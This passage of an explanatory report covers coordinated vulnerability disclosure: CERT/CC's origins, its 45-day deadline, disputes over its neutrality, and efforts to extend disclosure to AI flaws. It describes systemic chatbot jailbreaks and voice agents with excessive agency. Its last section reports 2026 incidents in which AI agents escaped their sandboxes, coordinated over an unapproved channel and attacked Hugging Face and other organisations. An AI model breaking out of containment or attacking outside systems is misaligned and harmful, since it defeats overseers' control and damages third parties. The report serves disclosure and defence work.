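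Publishing the reports is a cheaper check on a regulator that keeps both jobs. Outside researchers can already search the drug reports, calculate their own ratios and ask why the FDA has not responded to a high one. They will sometimes raise false alarms, particularly after publicity, and the FDA will have to spend time answering them. The check also depends on a complete public record, which the FDA did not provide for staplers.

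## The CERT Coordination Center and software vulnerabilities

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) takes in reports of *vulnerabilities*, flaws in software that an attacker could exploit, passes them to the vendors that make the software, and then publishes them. It cannot get a product withdrawn, as the FDA can, or waive a penalty, as the FAA does for pilots. Its main means of pressure is publication, which has had a deadline since 2000.

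### Origins and sponsors

On November 2, 1988, a self-copying program now known as the Morris worm began spreading across the early internet. It guessed passwords and slowed down the roughly 6,000 computers it entered. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) describes how two researchers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent 72 hours answering calls and coordinating the people at Berkeley and MIT who were trying to stop it. Neither wanted to do that again, and one of them, Bill Scherlis, wrote a memo proposing a permanent team. Twelve days after the outbreak, DARPA and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University agreed to set one up there.

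In announcing the new team, DARPA (1988) argued that no single organisation could keep enough in-house expertise to deal with such threats. The team would therefore build a network of contacts among technical experts, site managers, companies and officials. The list also included "investigative agencies, where appropriate", which looks more important after the dispute over Tor described below.

The centre has always depended on government money. DARPA paid at first, and the Defense Department was still funding it in 2000. CERT/CC now says that part of its funding comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks. The defence establishment still formally sponsors the institute that houses the centre. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's note for companies, explains that such an institute must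 be objective and free of conflicts of interest, must disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and generally may not compete with private firms.

CERT/CC thus sells no competing product and cannot punish anyone, so it is neutral in two of the three senses. It is harder to say whether it owes a duty to one side, because one of its sponsors may have its own uses for what the institute knows.

### From report to publication

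CERT/CC usually recommends that people report a flaw to the vendor first. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center can help when a vendor is unreachable, when several vendors may be affected, or when the vendor and the reporter disagree about whether a flaw is serious. If they disagree, the center may be able to test the software itself.

The reporter fills in an online form and receives a reference number by email. CERT/CC typically responds within 24 to 48 hours, though it can take longer to decide whether to accept the case. Its analysts try to verify the flaw, and they expect a demonstration of it or a proposed patch.

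CERT/CC declines many valid reports. It scores each report's severity partly by how widely the software is used, so it often declines reports of flaws in products with few users. It also generally declines when the reporter only wants an official identifier or a public notice, and it may turn down even a good report because it lacks staff time. NASA's aviation analysts read every report and ask for no proof, but they don't have to spend weeks negotiating with manufacturers over each one. Reporters who are turned away can still publish their findings, and CERT/CC suggests giving users enough detail to protect themselves without including a working attack.

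If CERT/CC accepts the case, it contacts the vendor, sets a provisional publication date and looks for other affected products. This search can be difficult even when nobody is hiding anything. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (November 16, 2026) described a mismatch between Apple's file system and several archive tools, packaging systems and other programs. The file system could treat "ß" and "ss" as the same in a file name, while the programs treated them as different. An attacker could use the alternative spelling to bypass a program's checks and overwrite a protected file. Someone who found this flaw in one archive tool would have no easy way of knowing which other programs had it.

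Other companies may have built the faulty code into their own products. CERT/CC calls them downstream vendors and, where possible, gets the patch to them privately before publication. If the original vendor never replies, CERT/CC still tries to warn the downstream vendors, sends the original vendor a reminder, and publishes.

The centre coordinated all this by email until 2020, when it introduced the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online workspace where the vendors, the reporter and the centre's staff can discuss a case together. CERT/CC argued that a shared space is faster when many vendors are involved and leaves the coordinator with less of the conversation to moderate. The hospital in the earlier example would have benefited from a discussion in which its three suppliers had to read one another's answers.

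Before publication, the flaw also gets an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone discussing it can tell they mean the same one. Some vendors may assign identifiers for their own products, and CERT/CC can assign them for other vendors' products. The vendor and the reporter usually see a draft of the public notice one or two weeks before publication. If the vendor disputes CERT/CC's assessment, CERT/CC will publish the vendor's statement too.

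CERT/CC makes the final decision on what appears on its site, but the reporter may publish at any time. A vendor therefore cannot keep a flaw secret just by persuading CERT/CC not to publish it.

### The 45-day rule

In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that, from around November 20, it would publish new vulnerabilities within 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Menke reported in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* that the centre would not distribute details of working attacks.

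Under its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC may publish before the usual deadline if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious. It may wait longer if the remedy requires changing an industry standard or a core part of an operating system, and it may decide not to publish at all. The starting point is slightly unclear, because under the policy the period starts with the initial report, but under the centre's instructions to reporters it starts with the centre's first attempt to contact the vendor.

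The disclosure deadline matters because CERT/CC has no legal power to make a vendor fix anything. A vendor that ignores a report without a deadline can expect the flaw to stay out of public view for a while, so it has little reason to hurry. Once a deadline is set, the vendor knows the date on which its customers will read about the flaw, even if it does nothing. CERT/CC doesn't have to convince the vendor that the flaw is severe first, and an engineer who wants time to work on the patch can show managers the date.

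The same promise gives reporters a reason to wait, because a fixed publication date is more attractive than an open-ended request for patience. CERT/CC says that in its experience, people who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have to release the information themselves to force the vendor to act.

A serious objection to the rule is that publishing an unpatched flaw informs attackers as well as users. CERT/CC replies that flaws often become public before a fix exists anyway, sometimes along with a working attack. It also considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization" and doubts that a shorter one would help. These judgments come from long experience, but the policy gives no figures on how often vendors meet the deadline or how often attackers exploit a flaw because the centre published it.

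The pressure from a public notice also varies by vendor. It is strong for a company that sells to security-conscious banks and absent for one that has gone out of business. The defunct company's former customers may learn of a flaw that nobody is going to fix, but they can at least stop using the product.

### Who hears first

KRACK, a weakness in Wi-Fi security, shows how the order of notification can matter. The Belgian researcher Mathy Vanhoef found that an attacker within range could make devices reuse encryption keys and so read some of their traffic. The fault lay in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so almost every maker of phones, computers and routers had to check its products. Vanhoef gives these dates on his website about the flaw.

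| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About July 14 | Vanhoef notified vendors whose products he had tested |
| July 15 | He notified OpenBSD, a free operating system |
| August 28 | CERT/CC, which he had since brought in, notified vendors broadly |
| August 30 | OpenBSD released a fix without explaining what it was for |
| October 16 | Vanhoef and CERT/CC told the public |

The first vendors had about three months to prepare, while those that heard from CERT/CC had seven weeks. Vanhoef created this difference unintentionally. He began by telling the companies he knew were affected, and their replies made him realise how many others there were. CERT/CC contributed a much longer list of contacts, and most vendors would have had more time if he had involved the centre at the start.

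OpenBSD released its fix early and quietly, with Vanhoef's agreement, after its lead developer objected to leaving a finished patch unused. Vanhoef later called his agreement a bad decision, because anyone who studied the change might have worked out the flaw while other companies' customers were still exposed. He wrote that OpenBSD would hear about future flaws closer to publication. This was understandable, but it meant that OpenBSD's users would get future fixes later, even though the project had acted quickly on this one.

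A few months afterwards, the industry left CERT/CC out of its response to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that could expose passwords and other secrets. Google's researchers had told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre in June 2017. The companies organised the response among themselves, and Intel told some large customers, including the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. It did not tell the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke on January 3, 2018. CERT/CC also learned of the flaws that day. CERT/CC's first public notice advised people to replace their processors, but it soon changed this advice to installing updates.

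The chipmakers had a reason to keep the group small, since premature publicity would have exposed nearly every computer in use. But they also had a commercial interest in choosing who could prepare before the flaws became public. Smaller cloud providers and software projects could start work only after attackers were able to read about the flaws. No rule required the companies to involve a coordinator, so its contacts and experience were of no use until disclosure.

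Even in a well-run case, coordinators cannot tell everyone at once. CERT/CC warns that the chance of a leak grows dramatically as more parties join, so it recommends shorter periods of secrecy for larger cases. When nobody knows who the downstream vendors are, publication may be the only way to reach them. Those vendors get no advance notice, and delaying publication would not change that.

### A reporter who fears the vendor

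Some vendors have threatened to sue people who reported flaws. CERT/CC suggests that reporters who expect this bring in a coordinator as a neutral third party, or as an "anonymizing proxy" that relays the report without revealing who sent it. The centre gives the vendor the reporter's name and contact details by default, so reporters who want to stay anonymous have to ask it not to.

According to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*, vendors on VINCE see only a display name that the reporter chooses. A person can also report without an account, but cannot take part in the discussion or see the case files. A reporter who later creates an account with the same email address can join in. This improves on the usual choice between being anonymous and being available for questions, at least for reporters willing to trust the centre with an email address.

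Mediation may help even when the vendor knows the reporter's name. A company that would read a stranger's email as an extortion attempt may respond more calmly to the same information from Carnegie Mellon. Some reporters also want to hand the work over because a case can take months of unpaid correspondence.

CERT/CC cannot grant reporters legal protection, and it warns them to check whether a non-disclosure agreement binds them before they contact it. The Justice Department's 2022 policy of not charging good-faith security researchers lowers the risk of federal prosecution, but K&L Gates point out that any administration can revise it, that it does not stop companies from suing, and that it leaves state computer-crime laws untouched. Contacting CERT/CC does not change the legal position of a reporter who broke a vendor's terms to find the flaw, and the centre can only make the vendor less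 likely to learn who the reporter is.

### Two disputes over neutrality

In April 2001, CERT/CC and the Electronic Industries Alliance, a trade association, set up the Internet Security Alliance. Companies that paid to join could receive the centre's warnings before the public did. This arrangement could help businesses protect important systems sooner, and their fees would make the centre less dependent on the government.

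But people had reported these flaws to CERT/CC for free so that vendors could fix them, and it was now using them to attract paying members. Companies that could not afford to join remained exposed without knowing it, and every extra recipient could leak the flaws. An outside recipient needs funding, but charging for early access gives it a financial interest in secrecy, which it is supposed to keep as brief as safety allows.

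Under the current policy, the centre may give early notice to people it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including vendors, outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk, and its own sponsors. An agency that funds the centre might well be able to help with a fix, but a foreign vendor could reasonably ask what else the agency does with the information.

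The second dispute began with research at the same institute. In July 2014 the Black Hat security conference cancelled a talk by two researchers from the institute's CERT division about identifying people who use Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. The university had not approved the material for release. Later that month the Tor Project, the nonprofit that develops Tor, announced that it had removed a group of computers from the network. Someone had been using them since January to try to identify users. The project thought the researchers were probably responsible, and said they had given it hints about the weakness but no full account.

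In November 2015 the Tor Project accused the FBI of paying the university at least $1 million for the research. The FBI called this inaccurate, and the university replied that it sometimes received subpoenas and took no money for complying. In February 2016 a federal judge in Seattle wrote that the Defense Department had funded the work and that the FBI had obtained information from it by subpoena. No public evidence has established that the FBI paid for the research. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, neither the FBI nor the university explained how the bureau had learned of the research.

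The absence of a payment does not settle whether reporters can trust CERT/CC. CERT/CC asks people who find flaws to give the maker a fair chance to repair them, and by the Tor Project's account its colleagues did not do that. The subpoena is more worrying for reporters, because a court could presumably demand a VINCE user's email address in the same way. The subpoena was lawful, and an honest institution could not simply have ignored it. NASA's aviation analysts avoid this problem by returning the identification strip to the reporter, but CERT/CC cannot easily do the same because its cases require weeks of conversation with the reporter.

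The centre kept its standing after both episodes. In August 2026 Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and vendors had trusted CERT/CC for decades.

### The load in 2025 and 2026

The CVE catalogue nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the catalogue under a contract with its only sponsor, CISA, which extended the contract at the last minute. Without the catalogue, vendors, coordinators and customers would have had no common source of new vulnerability identifiers. Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) reports that members of the catalogue's board announced a nonprofit foundation to take it over. They had long worried that depending on one government threatened the catalogue's neutrality and survival.

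In August 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said the catalogue's finances were sound. But CISA was still paying for it, so the board members' original concern remained.

By 2026, the problem was the number of vulnerabilities being reported. AI models had become good at finding flaws, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) put the year's likely total at about 66,000 new CVE entries, more than 46% above the original forecast. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that CISA was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time, clearly more than it had been a year earlier. GitHub, which hosts software projects and can assign CVE identifiers, had already published more than 7,000 in 2026.

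Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said that inaccurate AI-written reports had flooded software maintainers in the first four months of the year. Better models then began to produce mostly valid ones. Triage was still hard because the remaining false reports had become so convincing that maintainers sometimes found it quicker to change the code than to investigate. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of bounty programmes, which pay people for finding flaws, to the backlog. One of these programmes was run by cURL, a widely used data transfer tool.

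Katie Noble, a CVE board member who works at Intel, did not think the catalogue could keep up. Cerkovnik said it would find a way to scale. As an experiment, the programme has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain software. This could shorten the queue for identifiers, but somebody still has to check each flaw, contact the vendors and write the patch.

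The surge also creates reasons both to shorten the 45-day period and to lengthen it. A shorter period of secrecy makes sense because if one AI model can find a flaw, an attacker with a similar model probably can too, and attackers can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. But a volunteer who receives fifty valid reports in a month needs longer to fix them all. If the 45 days start with the report, a case that waits five weeks for an analyst at the coordinator leaves the vendor only ten days.

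In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury that uses AI to check and prioritise reports of software flaws. According to K&L Gates, it passes selected reports to VINCE for CERT/CC to coordinate. Moussouris said CERT/CC did not have enough analysts for a programme of that size, and warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be "a juicy target for adversaries". Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, thought private companies were already doing the job well. Automation can remove duplicates and obvious errors, but CERT/CC lacks the people to coordinate the remaining cases.

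The next day CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and their Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts published guidance for software companies. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends intermediaries for companies that cannot handle reports themselves, and as a supplement for those that can. An intermediary can answer researchers, assess flaws, assign identifiers and manage cases that involve many vendors. The guidance advises companies to check that the intermediary does not use a non-disclosure agreement to forbid disclosure, and to keep flaw reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them.

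The guidance names CISA and other national response teams as examples of intermediaries. It cites CERT/CC's handbook but does not suggest sending cases to the centre. Two months later, on September 17, CISA replaced VINCE for its own work with VINCE-NT, a version it hosts and manages itself. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that the agency expected to move active cases within weeks and promised easier reporting and better triage. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) says companies should now use the new system for anything they submit to CISA.

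CERT/CC was still publishing notices and linking to the original VINCE in November. But Americans who want to report a vulnerability through an intermediary can now choose between CISA, a government agency with its own platform, and the university centre that used to host coordination for both. CISA may be easier to fund and quicker to act. A researcher who distrusts the US government, or a vendor abroad, has more reason to prefer the university, even though that government pays for much of its work.

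## Adapting software disclosure to flaws in AI systems

CERT/CC's publication deadline pressures a vendor that can reproduce a flaw, write a patch and tell customers to install it. An AI developer may be unable to do any of these reliably. In the hospital example, the software leaves an allergy out of some notes but not others, a fix might not last, and other companies' models might have the same fault. The flaw also doesn't involve a break-in. Researchers have spent several years adapting software disclosure to such flaws, and in 2026 some of them released FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting them. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

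### Why AI flaws are a poor fit

A model can give different answers to the same request, so a failed attempt to reproduce a flaw may be weak evidence that the flaw is absent. Suppose the hospital's software omits the allergy in 2% of the consultations in which a patient mentions one, and that the runs are independent. If the developer replays 20 of these consultations, the chance of seeing no omission is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The developer could then honestly tell the hospital that it had found nothing wrong. It would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission.

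Checking a fix is just as hard. If a change to the model cut the error rate to 0.5%, the software would still have a 47% chance of completing 149 runs without an error, yet it would omit 5,000 allergies in every million such consultations.

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that repairing a model may require retraining it, which usually means taking it offline and can make it worse at ordinary tasks. When no repair is feasible, users have to decide whether to stop using the system. Developers may also update a model so often that nobody can establish when a fault began. Longpre and colleagues add that customers often cannot see which version they are using when the developer runs the model on its own servers. After the developer makes a change, the person who found the flaw may be unable to show that it existed.

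Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one model is often present in similar ones. Software vendors have the same problem when they share a component or a standard, as with the Wi-Fi weakness of 2017. A coordinator can look for products that use a faulty component, but two separately trained models may behave in the same faulty way without sharing any code to search for.

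Many AI flaws also have nothing to do with security. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that misleading prompts, poisoned training data and leaked data look like vulnerabilities but do not meet the definition used by the CVE catalogue, which covers weaknesses that break a security guarantee such as confidentiality. NVIDIA makes AI models as well as chips, so it has an interest in keeping models out of a public list of defects. But Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, also distinguish AI flaws from software flaws. Their *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* identifies 31 classes of AI vulnerability and judges most of them fundamentally different, often because they arise from the training data or the way a model learns.

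The usual disclosure process works well for ordinary coding faults in AI products. In early 2025, CERT/CC published notices about such faults in several products, including PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore goes too far in concluding that applying existing disclosure methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". However, CERT/CC has also handled flaws in how models behave, with less satisfying results. The paper calls for an independent third party, which it says would still struggle to protect trade secrets about data and models, get the right company to take responsibility, and decide what others need to know to learn from an incident.

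### CERT/CC's AI cases

CERT/CC's parent, the Software Engineering Institute, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. The institute's director, Paul Nielsen, said then that its research reinforced the need for a coordination centre for AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported. She says people who do report one often tell a single vendor without checking whether other companies' products have the same flaw.

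In one case, two people reported that certain ways of wording a request could get past the safeguards of most leading chatbots. In *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), CERT/CC gives the dates on which it contacted each company.

| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication on April 25 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 |
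| Meta | March 18 | 38 |
| X | April 8 | 17 |

The coordinator reached seven competitors, which would have been tedious for a reporter working alone. The notice also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected, but does not list Microsoft among the vendors that CERT/CC notified.

The outcome is less clear. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but it published a statement from only one, DeepSeek. DeepSeek considered the problem a traditional jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's restrictions, rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The notice lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the two flaws, but also names it among the services that have that flaw. The status of the other six vendors is "Unknown". Software customers can usually check whether they have installed the patched version, but chatbot users had no comparable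 way to tell whether the service was fixed or whether the fix would last.

A later case concerned companies that sell AI voice agents, which make and answer phone calls. Kriplani (2025), in *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency*, explains that a product from Retell AI had too few limits on what its agents could do, so fraudsters could use it to make fake calls in bulk. CERT/CC told Retell about the flaw on August 29, 2025, told four similar companies in late September, and made it public on November 24. Retell therefore had 87 days, nearly twice the usual 45. None of the five companies gave a statement.

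Retell's product ran on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI was not among the companies notified. That may have been reasonable, since the complaint was about limits that Retell had failed to add. With no patch to recommend, Kriplani advised people to be careful about what they tell an AI voice agent, and advised developers to restrict the agents' permissions and require human approval for risky tasks. Such a notice can still help users protect themselves, but there is no record in either case that the prospect of publication led to a lasting repair.

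### The 2025 proposal

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors, proposes a disclosure system designed for AI. The paper grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI, and people from 24 organisations helped write it, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and the Software Engineering Institute. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne used the workshop to draw attention to how methods of managing software vulnerabilities could be adapted to AI. HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd, which also had a representative among the contributors, have a commercial interest in the proposal because they sell the kind of reporting platform it recommends.

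The proposal begins with a standard form, the AI Flaw Report. This is how the pharmacist might fill it in.

| Field | The pharmacist's entry |
|---|---|
| System | Name and version of the note-taking software; underlying model unknown |
| Timestamps | Dates and times of the four consultations |
| Description of the flaw | The draft note omits an allergy that the patient mentioned |
| How to reproduce it | A recording with identifying details removed, and the draft it produced |
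| Policy violated | The seller's promise that notes will include safety-critical information |
| Tags to help set priorities | Health care; omission; possible physical harm |
| Frequency, for flaws in a model's output | 4 omissions in 200 notes in which the patient had mentioned an allergy |

Some fields are optional, and software fills in others. The frequency field differs most from an ordinary vulnerability report. A developer told that four notes in 200 were bad would know to test hundreds of consultations, whereas one told only of "four bad notes" might try ten and give up. But the pharmacist can only supply the frequency by checking the 196 good notes too, and few hospitals would have time for that. Requiring it would deter reports from people who come across flaws in their jobs, so Longpre and Appel only recommend it.

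The proposal also includes a checklist for outside testers and asks each developer to publish rules for good-faith testing. These rules would replace vague bans in the terms of service, such as those on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which could cover legitimate research. A developer would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken the rules. This protects researchers better than *Frontier AI Auditing*, which would require them to show that they had complied. The difference matters most when records are incomplete, as they may be after months of experiments with a changing model.

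Many developers offer only an email address for reporting flaws. Under the proposal, they would set up a channel that let people report anonymously and still answer questions while the developer reproduced and fixed the flaw. Developers would consider paying for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might help fix the flaw, including data suppliers, developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set a date for telling the public and consider requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how recipients could subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for instance, could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model and a government agency could receive every report about cybersecurity.

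Tags work only if someone knows which model is involved. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that companies often build models into products without telling the public. The pharmacist has written "unknown" on the form, so the center would have to ask the software firm which model it used, and the firm would need a reason to answer. A coordinator could reduce the number of letters the hospital writes, but it could not identify the model by itself.

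### FLARE-AI

Longpre then worked with a new group of researchers to build part of this system. They first examined twelve actual or proposed reporting forms.

| Run by | Forms examined | Systems people can report on | Fields per form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (two forms) | The developer's own | 7–20 |
| Security organisations | CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE's ATLAS | Any | 23–53 |
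| Incident databases and others | AI Incident Database, AI Vulnerability Database, AIAAIC, Mozilla's 0DIN, OECD | Any | 10–29 |

Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer had heard of CERT/CC or CISA. Each channel had its own form, with different questions and a different definition of what counted as a reportable problem. A researcher who found the same flaw in five companies' models had to fill in several overlapping forms, and developers showed little sign of passing reports on to their competitors.

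Long forms did not guarantee useful answers, either. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user had reached the model through a website, a direct connection or another company's product. Of these details, most forms asked only for the model's name. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, though recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first. The forms also rarely warned that evidence of some flaws, such as a model generating sexual images of children, may be illegal to possess or send.

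The first questions on the FLARE-AI form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs people reporting such material to specialist authorities and does not accept the material itself. The other answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30.

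The website then produces a machine-readable report and suggests where to send it. The reporter can download the report or choose from dozens of developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators. One option is CERT/CC's VINCE platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and the AI response team will review reports sent there and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected vendor.

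Between June and August 2025 the builders consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and four from CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. They ran into ambiguous terms, questions that lacked an "unknown" option, and no space to explain uploads. The builders changed all of these. Academics pointed out that some flaws, such as a model's tendency to flatter its users, look trivial in a single conversation but serious across millions. The form now has separate questions about harm to individuals and harm to society.

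These sessions were a reasonable way to improve a form, but the participants already knew how to find and describe a flaw. No hospital took part, and the sessions could not show whether a pharmacist would finish the form or whether a developer would act on it. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure the effect on the number of reports, the speed of triage and the quality of coordination.

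Unlike the proposed coordination center, FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so it cannot look for patterns across them. If the pharmacist reported to the software firm and the clinic in the other state reported to an incident database, nobody would necessarily compare the two reports. FLARE-AI also does not press companies for an answer or set a publication date. CERT/CC can do both, but it coordinates security vulnerabilities and already has more cases than its analysts can handle, so it might well decline a report about the missing allergies.

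### HackerOne's safe harbor

A simpler form does not help researchers who are afraid to use it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws, and that Congress had encouraged protection only for security research.

HackerOne published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, the new safe harbor accompanies a 2022 one for ordinary software that many companies have adopted. The new one was needed because the Justice Department's policy and the 2022 one were about security research. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne also wants to protect people who study AI safety and unintended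 behaviour.

Some cases of bad faith are clear, such as research done for extortion, which HackerOne excludes. It tells researchers to ask before doing anything borderline, and if they and a company disagree about good faith, both should look to common best practices in security research. This advice is sensible for someone testing a login page, but it offers less guidance to a researcher who wants to send a chatbot thousands of messages while posing as a suicidal teenager, because security testers have no established practice for that.

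It is unclear which leading AI developers have adopted the safe harbor. Anthropic hosts its disclosure form on HackerOne and OpenAI hosts one of its forms on Bugcrowd, but using a platform does not commit a company to every policy the platform publishes. Researchers therefore need to check the developer's current terms before they start, and again if the terms change during a long project.

### Attackers, boundaries and existing programmes

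An efficient way to circulate flaw reports could also help attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a target, and that someone could abuse automatic distribution if it lacked proper controls. Their main precaution is to store nothing centrally and let the reporter choose the recipients. They also designed the system to send full technical details to developers, but to send incident databases only what is already fit for the public. These precautions limit what a thief could take in one break-in, but each recipient still holds a copy that could leak.

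Secrecy is also harder to end when a flaw has no patch. A software coordinator can wait for the vendor's patch, but an AI developer could ask for more time indefinitely. In the meantime, many people post jailbreaks on social media. A coordinator could publish the consequences of a flaw and withhold the method, which would at least let customers take precautions. The missing allergies need even less secrecy, because knowing about them barely helps an attacker but lets a hospital check allergies by hand.

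Disagreement about what counts as a flaw is harder to resolve. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) extends disclosure to flaws beyond security. FLARE-AI's definition, which draws on that paper, covers violations of any policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so almost any bad answer could qualify. Longpre and colleagues concede that drawing the line requires judgements about how AI ought to behave, and that others may dispute theirs.

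Cattell and colleagues propose that an independent panel settle such disputes. Organisers tried this at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. They told participants what a model was for and which behaviours were in scope, asked for statistically valid reports, and referred disagreements to a panel. This showed that the procedure can work at an event with agreed rules. Elsewhere, a developer could reduce its number of official flaws by promising less, unless the panel enforced expectations that the developer had never written down. FLARE-AI avoids the dispute at submission by accepting every report, which is easier for reporters but leaves recipients with more to sort.

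NVIDIA's argument about the CVE catalogue is compatible with this wider approach. Security staff use CVE entries to decide what to patch, and a list full of unreliable answers would be less useful to them. That is a good reason to keep the missing allergies out of the catalogue, but it doesn't justify failing to record them elsewhere.

Developers can also reply that they already take reports. OpenAI, for example, has a disclosure policy and pays for reports of security flaws. These programmes are indispensable because only the company can retrain its model, and a reporter with an urgent flaw should normally start there. But Google's bounty covers only three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and Anthropic admitted people to its model safety bounty by invitation. Research reviewed in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that people who hunt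 for software flaws often complain of slow replies, arguments about severity and too little feedback.

An outside recipient could tell the other developers about a shared flaw and keep a dated record of when each one heard, though it would not necessarily be faster. Some evidence suggests that disclosure puts useful pressure on software companies. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which it greatly sped up the release of patches. CERT/CC's notices do not yet provide enough evidence to tell whether disclosure would have the same effect on AI developers, which depends partly on whether they can repair the flaw.

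## Where warnings went in the AI incidents of 2026

The hospital pharmacist needed to warn a developer, but in 2026 the more urgent warnings often had to go from a developer to an outside organisation. During training or testing, some AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' computers or sent them false information. The company running the agents had records of what they did but might not have read them. The affected organisation saw strange traffic or an ordinary-looking web form, and could rarely tell whose agent was responsible.

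The dates of five such incidents show where the time went.

| Incident | Event | Developer or tester noticed | Affected party told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 7–13 | Unclear, but there were signs from May | Found the attack itself | EU's AI Office, date unclear | Mid-July by Hugging Face, by July 21 by OpenAI |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Google heard at the end of July | Unclear | Unclear | By September 19 |
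| Trajectory Labs' agents at Epoch AI | October | October | Unclear | Unclear | November 13 |
| OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10 (the agency), about September 19 (prime minister's office) | September 24 |
| Anthropic's model and the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | Early October (the police) | By October 9 |

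### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, which tests whether they can write working attacks on known software flaws. It had put each agent in a separate sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents nevertheless communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

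Hugging Face went public first, describing an attack that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. Hugging Face could warn its users without OpenAI's help, but a victim cannot contact the responsible developer without knowing which one it is. A recipient with contacts at every large developer could have asked them all to check their logs, though this would have saved at most the few days before OpenAI came forward.

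Other companies also needed to know. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the agents launched the attack from a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer had left open an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code there. Modal's technology chief said the company's platform had not been compromised.

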